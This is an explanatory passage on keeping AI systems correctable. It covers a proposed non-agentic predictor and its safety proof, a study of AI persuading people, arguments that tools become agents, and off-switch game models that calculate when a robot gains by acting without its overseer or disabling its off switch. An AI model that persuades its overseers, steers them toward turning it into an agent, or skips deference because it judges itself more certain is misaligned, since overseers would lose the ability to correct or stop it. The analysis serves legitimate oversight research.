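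*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds requirements for training the predictor. The first is to separate facts from what people say. Language models learn to continue human text, including text by people who lie or fight for survival, so they may learn to do the same. The predictor would instead treat "someone wrote X" as an observation to explain, and separately estimate how likely X is to be true.

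The second requirement is that training must never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Suppose an election forecast changes how people vote. If developers kept whichever version of the predictor made the most accurate forecasts after release, they might select one whose forecasts came true because they influenced voters. Under this requirement, developers can use the election result as data for a later version, but not to choose among current versions.

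The predictor could also check the actions of other agents. It would compare the probability of a specified harm with and without an action, and block the action if:

log-odds of harm with the action − log-odds of harm without it ≥ α

Here α is a threshold that people choose. If an action would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3, so a threshold of 1 would block it. *AI Safety* (2026) supports using Scientist AI to supervise agents in this way, but alongside independent verification and other controls.

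The main safety argument is that a dangerous predictor is unlikely to arise by accident. To bring about a disaster that takes many steps, it would have to underestimate the danger repeatedly and consistently, and very few of the possible predictors would do that. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar scores on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

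These numbers are invented, and the proof is reassuring only if the real ones are small. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect small values but do not measure them. They concede that it is hard to tell from a predictor's answers whether its training met the second requirement. They also describe what sorting facts from claims must achieve, but do not give a finished method.

Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only harm from goals that arise within the predictor. With too little data or computing power, the predictor could still wrongly report that the programmer's database is junk. The argument also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may be false if a doctor urgently needs one.

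### Harm through persuasion

An AI system that cannot act may still persuade a person to act for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI systems persuade people in four experiments with 6,923 participants in total. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, then rated it again. The table shows how much further opinions moved towards the persuader's side than they did after a chat about a neutral topic.

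| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The AI also increased donations in the fourth experiment, where participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. On average, those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than those who had a neutral chat, while those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more.

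The AI's advantage over other persuaders seems to have come from the amount of information it gave, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it gave about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people were poor at telling when their partner was making things up. A designer could reduce an AI adviser's influence by keeping its messages short, but the adviser might still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

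Among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would offer little protection at an approval gate, where the programmer could approve an irreversible deletion after being persuaded only briefly.

However, the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade people, and none of the tasks involved approving an agent's actions. The study is good evidence that a recommend-only system with a goal could considerably influence its overseer, but not that a system without a goal would try to. It therefore weakens the case for approval gates more than the case for Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still misuse a Scientist AI to write propaganda.

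### Why tools become agents

A user could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what an agent should do next to achieve a goal, having software carry out the answer, reporting the result and asking again. Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of the system to block dangerous answers, but say that preventing people from turning the system into an agent will also take laws and international agreements.

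In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern gives two reasons to expect people to do this. The first is that human approval limits speed. If the overseer's decisions take half of the time, even an infinitely fast system can at most double the speed of the work. As the system gets faster, the overseer accounts for a larger share of the remaining time, so a company gains more by removing her.

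Gwern's second reason is that agency makes systems more capable. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. It can also choose to only answer questions, so in principle it can match any tool. This is a good argument that some choices improve performance, but those choices need not involve goals in the outside world. A program can choose which part of an X-ray to examine more closely without preferring that the patient be ill or well.

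Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might recommend being turned into an agent. If someone asks it for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources she has, those resources include the tool, and the best plan may be to turn it into an agent with that goal. The plan might not make this explicit, and could simply lead her to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

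One commenter objected that Google Maps gives a route and stops. Another replied that even a tool that stops after giving advice can recommend a plan that creates an agent. Armstrong's argument does not apply to a route planner, which considers only routes, but it might apply to a system that can consider any plan for running a company.

The systems companies have deployed since then support Gwern's economic argument more than Armstrong's. Developers turned language models from text predictors into agents by training them further and adding software that carries out their outputs. Many Claude Code users had switched off approval prompts before Anthropic stopped requiring them by default. Companies and users made these changes because they wanted agents, and they didn't need a tool's recommendation to do so.

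Change has been slower in medicine, where the AI systems in the screening and colonoscopy studies still advised doctors. Gwern expected regulation and fear of rare disasters to delay agents in some fields, so this does not contradict the essay. But it shows that people can resist the pressure for years where mistakes are serious and someone is legally responsible for them.

A company that keeps its systems as tools gets little protection if its competitors build dangerous agents. Bengio and colleagues therefore think countries and companies need to coordinate. They hope that a useful system without goals would make coordination easier, because people would have less to give up.

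### When does it pay an agent to defer?

Another approach is to build agents that have a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

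Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 90% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Switching off is worth zero. Acting immediately is worth:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

If the person always decides correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If she decides wrongly with probability q, she stops some good actions and allows some bad ones. Deferring is then worth:

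0.9 × 10 × (1 − q) − 0.1 × 20 × q = 9 − 11q

This is more than 7 only if q is below 2/11, or about 18%.

| Person's error rate (q) | Value of deferring | Value of acting | Better choice for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 7.0 | Defer |
| 10% | 7.9 | 7.0 | Defer |
| 18.2% | 7.0 | 7.0 | Either |
| 30% | 5.7 | 7.0 | Act |

Her decision is valuable because the robot can learn from it what she wants. A robot that is already certain of what she wants has nothing to learn, so it gains nothing by waiting for her decision and loses something whenever she makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

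The robot's incentive to defer can therefore disappear as its judgement improves. If the chance of a bad outcome fell from 10% to 1%, acting would be worth 9.7 and deferring 9.9 − 10.1q, so deferring would be better only if she was wrong less than about 2% of the time. If the robot is certain but wrong, it has the same incentive to ignore her. Making it less certain would help, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

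Real overseers make the two kinds of mistake at different rates. In the failure formula, deferring is worth 9(1 − w) − 2m, where w is the share of good actions overseers refuse and m is the share of bad actions they miss. Yan's participants, who supervised a simulated assistant, missed about 40% of unrequested actions and refused about 6% of necessary ones. At those rates, deferring would be worth about 7.7, so it would still be worthwhile. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. At that miss rate, deferring would be worthwhile only if they refused fewer than about 3% of good actions.

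Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people err less when more is at stake. In their model, the probability that the person allows an action of value U is:

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

A higher β means she is less reliable. If β is 5, she wrongly stops the +10 action about 12% of the time but allows the −20 action only about 2% of the time. Assuming that she makes fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher is reasonable if she can see how serious a mistake would be. It is too optimistic for approval prompts that hide the danger, because she cannot be more careful about a risk she does not know about.

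*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also finds that whether the robot defers depends on both how uncertain it is and how reliable the person is. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to repeated choices, with an AI system that learns when to ask and when to act. Such a system could spare the overseer unnecessary requests, but only if what it learns reflects the real risks.

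The original game also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth to her, but the programmer may not know this if she has forgotten what is in a folder. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the person and the AI each see only part of the situation, the AI can have new reasons to disable its off switch. Some simple measures meant to make it defer may then make it defer less.
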